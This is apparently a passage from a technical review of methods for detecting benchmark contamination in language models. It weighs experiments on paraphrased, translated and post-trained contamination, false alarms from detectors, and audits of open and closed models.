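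Even when a model answers, its answers may not show whether it has seen the text. In the tests by Janicki and colleagues, GPT-4o answered the DE-COP quiz readily and chose the verbatim passage for 75% of the older preprints, which it had probably seen, but also for 69% of those published after its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 92% and 82%. With about 100 preprints in each group, Claude's gap is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce. The AUC was between 0.42 and 0.56 for all six models, counting Llama's empty answers as wrong.

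These results come from a harsh test of the quiz, because Janicki and colleagues used one short passage per preprint, while Duarte and colleagues combined hundreds of answers for each book. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models had trained on the older preprints. But the high scores on new preprints show that recent models can often pick out original wording they have never seen, so a one-letter answer can still fail premise 3 even when it avoids a refusal.

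### Does post-training erase the trace?

Post-training produces both refusals and chat habits, but in small open models it mostly doesn't remove the memory itself. Lau and colleagues compared five base models with fine-tuned versions, some of which had also been trained on preferences. They gave all of them plain text, without a chat template.

| Model | AUC before post-training | AUC after fine-tuning |
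|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| RWKV-4 3B | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| RWKV-4 14B | 0.968 | 0.982 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.910 | 0.859 |

Only OLMo's AUC fell, and the drop could easily be chance because that model had just six seen datasets. Across all eight post-trained versions, the method caught 81 of 90 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 8 of 128 unseen ones, almost the same rates as for base models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and frontier models get far more post-training, so the result may not carry over to them.

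Recitation seems to survive less well. Qwen3's rate of exact completions on MATH-500 problems fell from 43.6% to 7.4%. A modest drop in per-token accuracy can cause a fall this large. If a model gets each token right 96% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 44% of 20-token endings. At 88%, it will complete only 8%. Lau and colleagues supply the true text before each position, so one mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

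*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) found an even larger gap for two models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the larger model reproduced the rest exactly for 2.6% of them, while Wu and colleagues had measured 54.6% for the Qwen model it was made from. Anand supplied the problems as plain text, so a chat template can't explain the difference. If the Qwen model trained on those problems, the DeepSeek model is contaminated too, because it started from the Qwen model's weights. Anand considers the low completion rate consistent with a false negative but not proof of one, and advises auditors to treat a negative result as weak evidence.

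Reinforcement learning can weaken other signals too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, using worked answers from a stronger model. Three simple detectors based on token probabilities separated these questions from the other half with an average AUC of about 0.73. The AUCs fell after a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions and kept falling as training continued.

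The benefit to the model's scores lasted longer than those signals. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data throughout. That stage narrowed the gap from 8.8 points to 5.1. Wang and colleagues found that the contaminated model had become more confident in its answers to both seen and unseen questions, which left the detectors with less of a difference to measure.

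Post-training can also make contamination show up in scores again. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) further pre-trained four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two test sets near the beginning, and trained clean versions the same way for comparison. Scores on the leaked tests jumped at first, but by the end of pre-training the contaminated models did about as well as the clean ones. When both versions then underwent reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on clean data, the contaminated ones came out ahead by more than two points in almost every case.

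On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, a two-point gap is within the sampling error for any one model, so the evidence is that the gap appeared across models and on both mathematics and programming tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained each version only once, so chance variation between training runs may also explain some of the differences. If the result holds, an auditor can't rule out contamination in a chat model by testing its base model, because contamination that had no visible effect on the base model's scores may still raise the chat model's.

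## Training on test items in other words or with added reasoning

Most black-box tests check whether a model has memorized the exact wording of a test item. But a model can also learn an item from a paraphrase, a translation or a worked solution, and its score may then rise without it memorizing the original wording. Premise 1 fails for these tests in that case, because exposure hasn't left the trace they look for.

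### Paraphrased items

Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, fine-tuned five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on general instructions mixed with half the items of a benchmark. The benchmarks were GSM8K, ARC-C, part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They trained some models on the original items and others on GPT-4's paraphrases of them.

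The table shows the average gain over models trained without the benchmark items. The last column gives the largest share of contaminated items that any of seven detectors caught on Llama 3.1 8B, using cut-offs that wrongly flag 5% of clean items. Random guessing that flagged 5% of clean items would also catch 5% of contaminated ones.

| Training data | Gain on the half trained on | Gain on the other half | Trained-on items caught |
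|---|---|---|---|
| Original items, one copy | 22 points | 12 points | 12% |
| Original items, five copies | 36 points | 9 points | 40% |
| Paraphrases, one copy | 10 points | 7 points | 6% |
| Paraphrases, five copies | 13 points | 7 points | 7% |

Training on paraphrases raised scores much less than training on the originals did, but the detectors found almost no sign of it. All seven detectors need token probabilities, so an auditor with black-box access couldn't have used them. The detectors were also poor at catching a single copy of the original wording, so only the five-copy rows show clearly how much paraphrasing reduces detection.

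Dekoninck and colleagues also tried CleanEval, which scores the model on a reworded benchmark and so needs only its text output. When Llama 3.1 8B had trained on five copies of the original items, rewording the test lowered its accuracy on them from 92.7% to 82.1%. When it had trained on paraphrases, rewording lowered its accuracy only from 64.0% to 63.5%, because it had never depended on the original wording.

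Their conclusion that paraphrasing evades all current detection methods is too broad. They didn't run the recitation test or the quiz of Golchin and Surdeanu because, they argued, both rely on dataset names, which fine-tuning data may not contain. ConStat also detected models that had trained only on reworded test items when it used newly written items as the comparison.

Models recite test items less accurately when the wording differs from what they trained on. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math, whose developers confirm that they trained it on the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. The researchers gave the model the first 40% of each GSM8K question, sampled 16 completions, and kept the one closest to the true ending. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.55 for original questions and 0.21 for paraphrases. Testing on paraphrases reverses the usual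 situation, in which a model trains on reworded items and is tested on the originals, but the mismatch in wording should matter in both directions.

### Translated items

Translation removes even more of the original wording. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on the test sets of MMLU, ARC-C and MathQA translated into one of seven languages, then tested the models in English. Llama's accuracy on MathQA rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the language. On MMLU it rose from 64% to between 65% and 81%, with the largest gains from French, Italian and Spanish. On ARC-C it sometimes fell, possibly because the translations were poor.

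The models went through the translated test sets 36 times, so the experiment shows that a model can use in English what it learned in another language, but it doesn't show how much a few translated copies in a huge training corpus would help. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that English MMLU scores rose for all four open models trained on increasing amounts of benchmark data in Arabic.

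One detector that Yao and colleagues tried prompts the model to write out a question's answer options. On MMLU, the clean Llama model matched 10% of the option text, and the model trained on the English test set matched 73%. The models trained on translations of the test set matched only 2% to 5%, so an auditor would have ranked them as less contaminated than the clean model.

Their own test, called choice confusion, replaces a question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier, because most of the new options have nothing to do with it. A model that has only memorized which answers are correct will recognize every option as a correct answer. The clean Llama model's accuracy rose from 64% on the original MMLU to 90% on the altered one, while the accuracy of the model trained on the French version fell from 79% to 36%. In 41 of the 42 combinations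 of model, benchmark and foreign language, the contaminated model gained less than the clean one, or lost accuracy.

A small gain is poor evidence of contamination when the first score was high. The French-trained model scored 95% on MathQA, so it could gain at most five points, whereas the clean model gained 14. A model that scored 95% through skill alone would look just as suspicious. The drops in MMLU scores are much harder to explain without contamination.

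### Reasoning models with contaminated fine-tuning

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them by fine-tuning on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues examined contamination at two points in this process. They used six benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the easier AMC 2023, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

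The experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained the model on half the questions from each benchmark, with worked answers from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The training data included three copies of each question and answer, mixed with 10,000 other examples. This inflated scores by 8.8 points, about 5 of which remained after reinforcement learning on clean questions. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B inflated the average score by 7.4 points, of which 6.3 remained after reinforcement learning.

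The second set of experiments contaminated models that could already reason well, in a last round of fine-tuning that used only test questions with worked reasoning. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen from 59.8% to 69.2%. The gains were smaller for OpenThinker3-7B (42.5% to 47.3%) and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (54.4% to 57.1%).

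Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors, eight of which need token probabilities. The table gives AUCs, averaged over the six benchmarks, for the two text-only detectors and three of the other eight. The first two columns of figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last is the average for the four reasoning models.

| Detector | Access needed | After contaminated fine-tuning | After 156 steps of reinforcement learning | Reasoning models contaminated last |
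|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a cut-off question | Text | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| CDD (similarity of repeated answers) | Text | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Loss (average probability of the answer's tokens) | Probabilities | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Min-K% (the same for the least likely 20% of tokens) | Probabilities | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| LiRA (probabilities compared with a second model's) | Probabilities | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

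These averages are rough, because half of an AIME contest is only 15 questions and counts as much as the 337 questions from OlympiadBench.

Reinforcement learning hid the contamination from auditors who could see probabilities, but auditors who could see only text had almost no signal even before it. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning taught the models to predict the answer from the question, so they didn't need to learn the question's wording. Even the loss detector had an AUC of just 0.52 when Wang and colleagues applied it to the question's tokens instead of the answer's. Long reasoning also varies between attempts, so CDD has few near-identical answers to count.

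### Why reinforcement learning closes the gap

The training method in these experiments was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. To keep training stable, GRPO uses clipping, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. For example, if the limit is 20% and a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, that answer stops raising the token's probability once it reaches 0.12.

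Wang and colleagues argue that clipping hides the evidence. The loss detector depends on the model being more confident in its correct answers to questions it has trained on than in those to new questions. Its correct answers to new questions are more varied, and they include some it considered unlikely. Clipping mostly reduces the influence of these unusual answers, so the model learns mainly from its typical answers and grows more confident in them. Confidence on new questions has more room to rise, so the gap in confidence narrows.

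They tested this by switching clipping on and off. The loss detector had an AUC of 0.75 before reinforcement learning. After GRPO, its AUC was 0.61 with clipping and 0.73 without. After RAFT, a simpler method that trains the model on its own correct answers and has no clipping, the AUC was 0.78. Adding clipping and a related weighting to RAFT lowered it to 0.58, and removing the clipping but keeping the weighting raised it to 0.74.

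This comparison is better evidence than the mathematical derivation, which assumes that the reinforcement learning uses the benchmark's own questions, but the main experiment used others. The comparison may also be flawed, because Wang and colleagues stopped any run before the model collapsed. Clipping is partly meant to prevent collapse, so some runs without it may have been shorter. But RAFT ran for the full 156 steps and the AUC was still 0.73.

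Forgetting is a less likely explanation. When the team fine-tuned the contaminated model for another four passes over clean data, the detectors worked about as well as before and the scores kept rising.

The detectors did poorly even on reasoning models that were contaminated at the end of training, with no reinforcement learning afterward. Fine-tuning had raised the models' confidence by a similar amount on the half of the questions they trained on and the half they didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned ways of reasoning that they could apply to similar questions. Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, though, so the probabilities alone don't establish that the models had become better at the new questions.

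### Test questions used in reinforcement learning

Contamination can also occur during reinforcement learning if a developer rewards the model for solving test questions. The model then trains on its own answers, so there may be no outside text for it to memorize.

Wang and colleagues found little benefit from including test questions in a short trial of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.7% when the training included the questions and 40.5% when it didn't. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.6% with the questions and 35.4% without them. Longer training on the same questions could have a larger effect.

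*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors do little better than guessing on contamination from RL post-training. It introduces RL-MIA, a benchmark for comparing detectors of such contamination, and a new method called Self-Critique, which improves AUC by up to 30%. If an older method has an AUC of 0.50, this would raise it to 0.65 if the gain is relative, or 0.80 if it is in percentage points. The 30% figure is the best result, so an auditor should expect a smaller gain.

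### Answering without written steps

A model that has learned the answer to a test item may be able to give that answer without working it out. Lan and colleagues built the Zero-CoT Probe on this idea ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). With open models, they begin the reply with words that announce the final answer, so the model has to give it immediately. With closed models, they ask for only the answer.

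An able model can solve easy problems without writing any steps, so Lan and colleagues made a second version of each question, with a different story and different numbers but the same steps. In one GSM8K question, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the answer is 160 pages per book. In the new version, a stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. A model that calculates the answer without writing steps should do about equally well on both versions, but remembering "160" doesn't help with the second.

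The table shows the model's accuracy when it answers without writing out steps. GSM1K is a set of problems in the style of GSM8K, published after the model's training cutoff. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems. For the last two rows, the team fine-tuned the model on six paraphrases of each item in one half of Omni-MATH, then applied GRPO.

| Model and questions | Original version | New numbers |
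|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K training items | 45.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training items | 53.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (not seen) | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, half of Omni-MATH seen as paraphrases | 26.1% | 17.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, other half of Omni-MATH | 13.8% | 12.3% |

The signal remained after both paraphrasing and reinforcement learning, and measuring it requires only text. The difference disappeared when Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, because the model then solved about 96% of both versions of the GSM8K questions.

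When a model gets nearly everything right, its scores can't show a difference in difficulty, so those equal scores don't prove that the two versions are equally difficult, although Lan and colleagues treat them as proof. People who write problems tend to choose convenient numbers, and a language model that changes them may make the mental arithmetic harder. Even a clean model would then do better on the originals. The GSM1K and held-out Omni-MATH rows are the best evidence against this objection, because the team altered those questions in the same way and the gap was only 1.5 points. MATH has no matching control, although awkward numbers alone probably don't explain its 18-point gap.

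The probe converts the p-value p of the accuracy gap into a "contamination confidence" score. For p below about 0.37,

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) and confidence = B / (1 + B).

A p-value of 0.05 gives B ≈ 2.5 and a confidence of 0.71. B is the strongest support for contamination that the p-value could provide, so the confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, starting from even odds. It doesn't measure how severe the contamination is, although Lan and colleagues also present it that way, because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. In their own test on Omni-MATH, a 10-point gap gave a confidence of 0.58 with 50 questions and 1.00 with 1,000.

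They also ran the probe on two closed models. Without written steps, GPT-4o solved 38.0% of the original MATH-500 problems and 32.9% of the altered ones, which gave a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 solved 39.6% and 37.6%, which gave a confidence of 0.55. They suggest that OpenAI filtered the training data more thoroughly for GPT-5.1.

The GPT-5.1 result is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated, because the same text-only measure also did not flag Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500. Qwen's accuracy was 34.0% on the original problems and 32.4% on the altered ones, which gave a confidence of 0.52. Yet its token probabilities gave a confidence above 0.998, and Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. Lan and colleagues also expect that asking a closed model to skip its reasoning may work less well as developers train models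 to reason by default.

### When practice becomes skill

Dekoninck and colleagues found that fine-tuning on paraphrased items raised accuracy by seven points even on the half of the benchmark that the models hadn't trained on. The models couldn't have remembered those answers from the fine-tuning, so they had learned something that carried over to new items. It is debatable whether a score raised this way is still invalid.

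Spiesberger and colleagues measured how far such gains spread. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both the half used for training and the other half, but stayed at 28% to 30% on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles. They call this pattern shallow generalization. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but weren't duplicates barely changed the score.

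The effect was different when Olmo 3 trained on rewritten versions of half of MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on that half and 54% on the other, and from 55% to 67% on HumanEval, a separate benchmark. Training on exact copies instead raised accuracy more on the half trained on (63%), but barely raised it on the other half (49%) and lowered the HumanEval score to 49%. At least in this case, the model learned a transferable skill from the rewritten tasks but mostly memorized the exact copies.

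The effect doesn't require extreme contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from Olmo 3's training data that about 4 in 10,000 examples duplicate the content of any given MBPP item. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples that included four rewritten versions of each item in half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57% to 51% between the fifth and tenth passes.

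One can argue that such scores are valid because a model that solves puzzles it has never seen has the skill to solve them, and how it acquired the skill doesn't matter to someone who needs puzzles solved. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this argument, noting that developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and that models may be useful even if they generalize only to tasks close to that data. Kocyigit and Yildirim add that the result depends on the training method. In their experiments, larger models trained with reinforcement learning gained more generalizable ability from leaked items, while larger models that were fine-tuned memorized more.

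The opposing argument is that most people read a MuSR score as evidence of general reasoning ability, so a 20-point rise that doesn't extend beyond the benchmark is misleading. It also makes comparisons between models unreliable, since a model that was trained on MuSR-like puzzles can outscore a better reasoner that wasn't. Yao and colleagues go further and define contamination itself as acquiring knowledge of the test that doesn't generalize.

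The MuSR result is weaker support for this view than it looks. Olmo 3 scored close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing on TrueDetective both before and after training, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. Spiesberger and colleagues call the flat score only weak evidence against transfer. Better teachers produced larger gains, so some of the gain may also have come from imitating Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the worked answers.

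Whether the score is valid therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. If contamination means that the training data contained test items, verbatim or altered, all these models are contaminated. After training on five copies of the paraphrases, the models of Dekoninck and colleagues had gained 13 points on the items they trained on and 7 on the rest. The extra 6 points are specific to the trained items and don't reflect improvement on new ones. The 7 points count towards a claim about questions of the same kind. A claim about general ability also needs a gain on other benchmarks, such as the gain seen on HumanEval.

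Contamination becomes harder to detect as the gain spreads to unseen items, because many detectors rely on a difference between seen and unseen items. Training on test items raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR by 20 points, but its accuracy ended up at about 86% on both halves of the benchmark, so comparing the halves would not have revealed the contamination.

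## False alarms, and disagreement among detectors

A detector can also flag a benchmark that the model never trained on. Premise 3 fails when the age of a text, its topic, a predictable ending or the model's general ability makes the output look memorized. Premise 4 often fails too, because a cut-off chosen on one model and dataset may not suit another. Detectors frequently disagree when researchers run several on the same data.

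### Endings that a model can guess

Completion tests are most prone to false alarms when little text is left to complete. Anand ran one on seven open models and flagged a problem if the model's continuation had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75 against the true ending. With 60% of each MATH-500 problem shown, 36% of the problems had eight words or fewer left. For Olmo 3 7B, the test flagged 11.8% of those problems and none of the problems with 25 or more words left. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 31.5% and 5.5%.

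Short endings are also easier to reproduce from memory, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the flags are false. The 2026 AIME contest is a cleaner test because it took place after the release of all seven models. When shown 80% of each problem, the models completed an average of 6.2% of the problems exactly, and every model completed at least one. None completed any exactly when shown 40% or 60%. AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a reader can often guess from the rest of the problem.

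Wording shared between problems explained 21% of the 384 MATH-500 flags, though Anand had predicted at least 30%. Anand measured this by comparing each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. More often, the start of a problem largely determined its ending, for example because the last words repeated a quantity already defined. An auditor therefore can't remove most of these false alarms with a list of stock phrases.

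Olmo 3's flags also didn't match the available evidence of exposure. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems with a passage in a large collection of web text, and 16 of the 163 with no passage there or in the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor. This comparison is indirect because Olmo 3's own training data has no searchable index.

### Telling old text from new without a model

To test a detector, researchers need some text that the model was trained on and some that it wasn't. When the training data is unpublished, they usually treat old text as training data and text from after the model's release as unseen. The two groups then also differ in age, so a detector could score well by only telling old text from new.

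Membership inference means working out whether a model trained on a particular text. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers that predict this from the text alone, without consulting the model. On a fair test, a blind classifier should do no better than guessing, but theirs beat the best published detector on all eight datasets they tried.

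One of these datasets, WikiMIA, takes its seen passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen passages from pages about events from 2023 onward. Das and colleagues extracted the dates in each passage and called the passage seen if the latest date fell before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule caught 52.3% of the seen passages. A classifier based on which words a passage contains caught 94.7%, while the best detector that used a model caught only 43.2%.

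Choosing texts closer in date reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Another dataset compares research papers from February 2023 with those from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", formatting code for a conference with a March deadline. At a 1% false positive rate, a blind classifier that looked for telltale words caught 2.7% of the seen papers, and the best detector caught 2.5%. Neither is far above the 1% expected from guessing.

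These results mean that a good score on such a dataset is no evidence that a detector can recognize exposure, because a method that can't recognize it scores higher. They don't prove that the detectors were responding to dates. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate these detectors, used a classifier based on words alone and likewise found strong differences between the seen and unseen text in six datasets.

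The problem may affect DE-COP, the book quiz described earlier. Its collection of books extends one of the eight datasets, and Das and colleagues expected the extended collection to have the same flaw but didn't test it. A difference in age would affect DE-COP less directly, since the model has to tell a passage from paraphrases of that passage.

Shihab and colleagues require a blind check in every audit and treat the comparison as invalid if a classifier can separate the seen and unseen text. Six of their own test set-ups failed this check because the seen and unseen text came from different collections.

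### Results when the seen and unseen text match

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in age between seen and unseen text. They tested Pythia models on passages from the Pile, the public collection that Pythia trained on, and took the unseen passages from the part that its creators had held out. Five gray-box detectors did little better than guessing. On Wikipedia passages, their AUCs for the largest model (12 billion parameters) ranged from 0.52 to 0.58. Code from GitHub was the only text on which any AUC exceeded 0.6. Duan and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of success probably came from using newer text as the unseen group.

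They suggest that a single passage leaves little trace because models usually go through their training data only about once. The unseen passages also overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia passage appeared somewhere in the training data, and for biomedical papers the figure was 41%. When the team changed a small fraction of a seen passage, the detectors classified it as unseen, often more confidently than they did for text that was actually unseen.

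Fu and colleagues obtained similar results when they tested the assumptions behind published detectors. Their review of 50 papers identified eight such assumptions, and they ran experiments on three:

- Absolute probability: a model gives seen text a higher probability than unseen text.
- Verbatim memorization: a model can reproduce the rest of a seen text from its beginning.
- Generation variation: a model's output varies less when it continues a seen text.

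Fu and colleagues used token probabilities for all three, including the last two, which sound like black-box tests. For memorization, they counted how often the true next token was among the model's 5, 15 or 25 most likely choices. For variation, they measured how evenly the model spread its probability over those choices. An auditor who sees only text has less information, so the results are discouraging for black-box tests, but the study didn't directly test methods such as CDD, which compares whole answers.

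On pre-training data, averaging over all the measures gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53 for every kind of text tested, with both Pythia and OLMo 2. Results for fine-tuning data varied much more. On one medical dataset, a measure of the text's overall probability had an AUC of 0.994, and the variation measures had AUCs of about 0.93. The memorization measures did no better than guessing on the same data, with AUCs between 0.41 and 0.49, so a recall test can fail even where probabilities separate training text from other text almost perfectly.

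Fu and colleagues then compared the perplexity of seen and unseen text on different subjects. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Pythia's average perplexity was 13.2 on YouTube subtitles it had trained on and 8.0 on research papers it hadn't. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of exposure would therefore tend to flag the papers and pass the subtitles. With mixed subjects, the detector's AUC depended mainly on which subject was easier to predict.

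These results are for single passages, which are harder to classify than whole datasets.

### Does the context-flip score follow exposure?

Lau and colleagues also used newer text as their unseen data when they tested the context-flip score, which measures how often related text makes a model's correct predictions incorrect. They checked in several ways whether differences in the text could explain their results.

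A blind classifier trained on the same datasets had an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.952 for the flip score, so the seen and unseen datasets did differ noticeably in their wording. At a 5% false positive rate, however, the blind classifier identified none of the seen datasets, while the flip score identified 89%. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but this comparison doesn't establish how much of the 0.952 came from exposure.

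The experiment with randomly chosen datasets was a stronger check. The team fine-tuned each of the 14 models on four random selections from 16 datasets that were too new for any of them to have seen, so exposure no longer depended on a dataset's age or subject. The table compares its AUCs for whole datasets with those from the main test. The zlib score adjusts for repetitive text by comparing how well the model predicts a text with how much a standard compression program can shrink it.

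| Detector | Access | Main test (old and new text) | Random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Probabilities | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Flip score | Text | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| zlib | Probabilities | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| Word-for-word continuation | Text | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| SimMIA | Text | 0.674 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | Probabilities | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| Loss | Probabilities | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| SA-MIA | Text | 0.562 | 0.835 |

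The zlib score fell almost to chance, which suggests that some of its earlier success came from differences between the datasets. The flip score fell too but remained well above 0.5. The two tests used different models and datasets, so the drop of 0.094 doesn't measure how much of the original AUC came from differences in the text. Fine-tuning makes exposure unusually concentrated, which probably explains why Loss and Min-K% improved so much. SA-MIA went from last place to nearly level with the flip score, so a detector's rank in one setting is weak evidence of its rank in another.

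Lau and colleagues also tracked Pythia-410M's scores during this fine-tuning. At the start, the datasets used for training and the other datasets had the same average score, 0.093. After one pass, the training datasets scored 0.207 higher, while the others stayed flat.

The most convincing check used GSM8K's mathematics questions and MBPP's programming tasks, which a blind classifier can tell apart perfectly. The team fine-tuned Pythia-410M on both datasets, only one, or neither, making four passes over the data.

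| Datasets trained on | Flip score for GSM8K | Flip score for MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Only GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Only MBPP | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The ranking of the two datasets reversed with the training data, and their flip scores were nearly equal when the model had trained on both or neither. If the score had depended on the type of text, the same dataset should have ranked first every time. This is good evidence that the score responds to exposure, but it comes from one small model that had just gone through the data four times. The score was far less informative on much stronger models.

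### Strong models also predict new text well

Lau and colleagues audited Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, comparing each model's scores with its scores on text from 2026. The table shows some of the results. A higher score suggests exposure.

| Text | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
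| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Wikipedia is in almost every large training set, yet DeepSeek V3's contamination score for it was lower than for the Reddit posts from 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores for Wikipedia and biomedical papers were slightly higher than for the new text, but the 95% intervals overlap. For all three models, MMLU, which has been public since 2020, had a lower score than either 2026 dataset. Taken at face value, this would mean that MMLU is less contaminated than text that may not have existed when the models were trained.

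Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the models' accuracy, which leaves few wrong predictions for the added context to fix. Suppose a model predicts 99% of 1,600 tokens correctly and gets 16 wrong. If the context fixes half of those errors and spoils 1% of the correct predictions, the score depends on 8 corrections and about 16 new errors. Chance alone could then move the score by almost 0.2 in either direction.

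A shortage of flips is probably only part of the explanation. It would make the scores noisy, but the 95% intervals for prose in this audit were only 0.11 to 0.24 wide. Intervals of that size would easily reveal a gap of about 0.41, the average difference between seen and unseen text in a test of six open models. Strong models also predict unseen prose well, which raises its score.

These audits also show how premise 4 can fail. In the GSM8K and MBPP experiment, a cut-off of 0.33 would have separated seen from unseen datasets perfectly. In these audits, the same cut-off would flag the 2026 Reddit posts for all three models. DeepSeek V3 is older than those posts, so at least its flag would be false.

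### Five detectors on the same benchmarks

In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou compared five detectors on eight benchmarks and four models: GPT-4, a Claude 3 model, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B. Three of the detectors need only text: a version of the Data Contamination Quiz, the completion test from *Time Travel in LLMs*, and a new quiz in which the model picks which of four items comes next in the dataset. The other two, Min-K% and a test of whether the model assigns a higher probability to the dataset's original order than to other orders, need token probabilities.

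The verdicts often conflicted. In the quiz, the Claude 3 model picked the original wording for 91% of GSM8K test items and 90% of HumanEval items, where guessing would give 25%. But in the completion test, it reproduced none of the ten items sampled from either benchmark. The quiz may have detected memory that the completion test missed, or the synonyms may have made the original wording easy to identify. Samuel and colleagues suspect the second explanation, because quiz scores were high for most benchmarks. They had no quiz on text the model couldn't have seen, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

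They also deliberately contaminated Llama 2 70B by fine-tuning it for three passes on known shares of six benchmarks, keeping the questions but replacing the answers with reasoning written by Llama 2. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. For Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, the table gives the drop in the reported value.

| Benchmark | Share trained on | Wording quiz | Next-item quiz | Drop in Min-K% value |
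|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 1.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 3.9 |
| ARC-C training | 50% | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 1.8 |
| ARC-C test | 0% | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.36 | 1.7 |
| DROP training | 50% | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 1.8 |
| DROP test | 0% | 0.38 → 0.33 | 0.31 → 0.24 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 1.7 |
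| GSM8K training | 25% | 0.60 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.21 → 0.30 | 1.7 |

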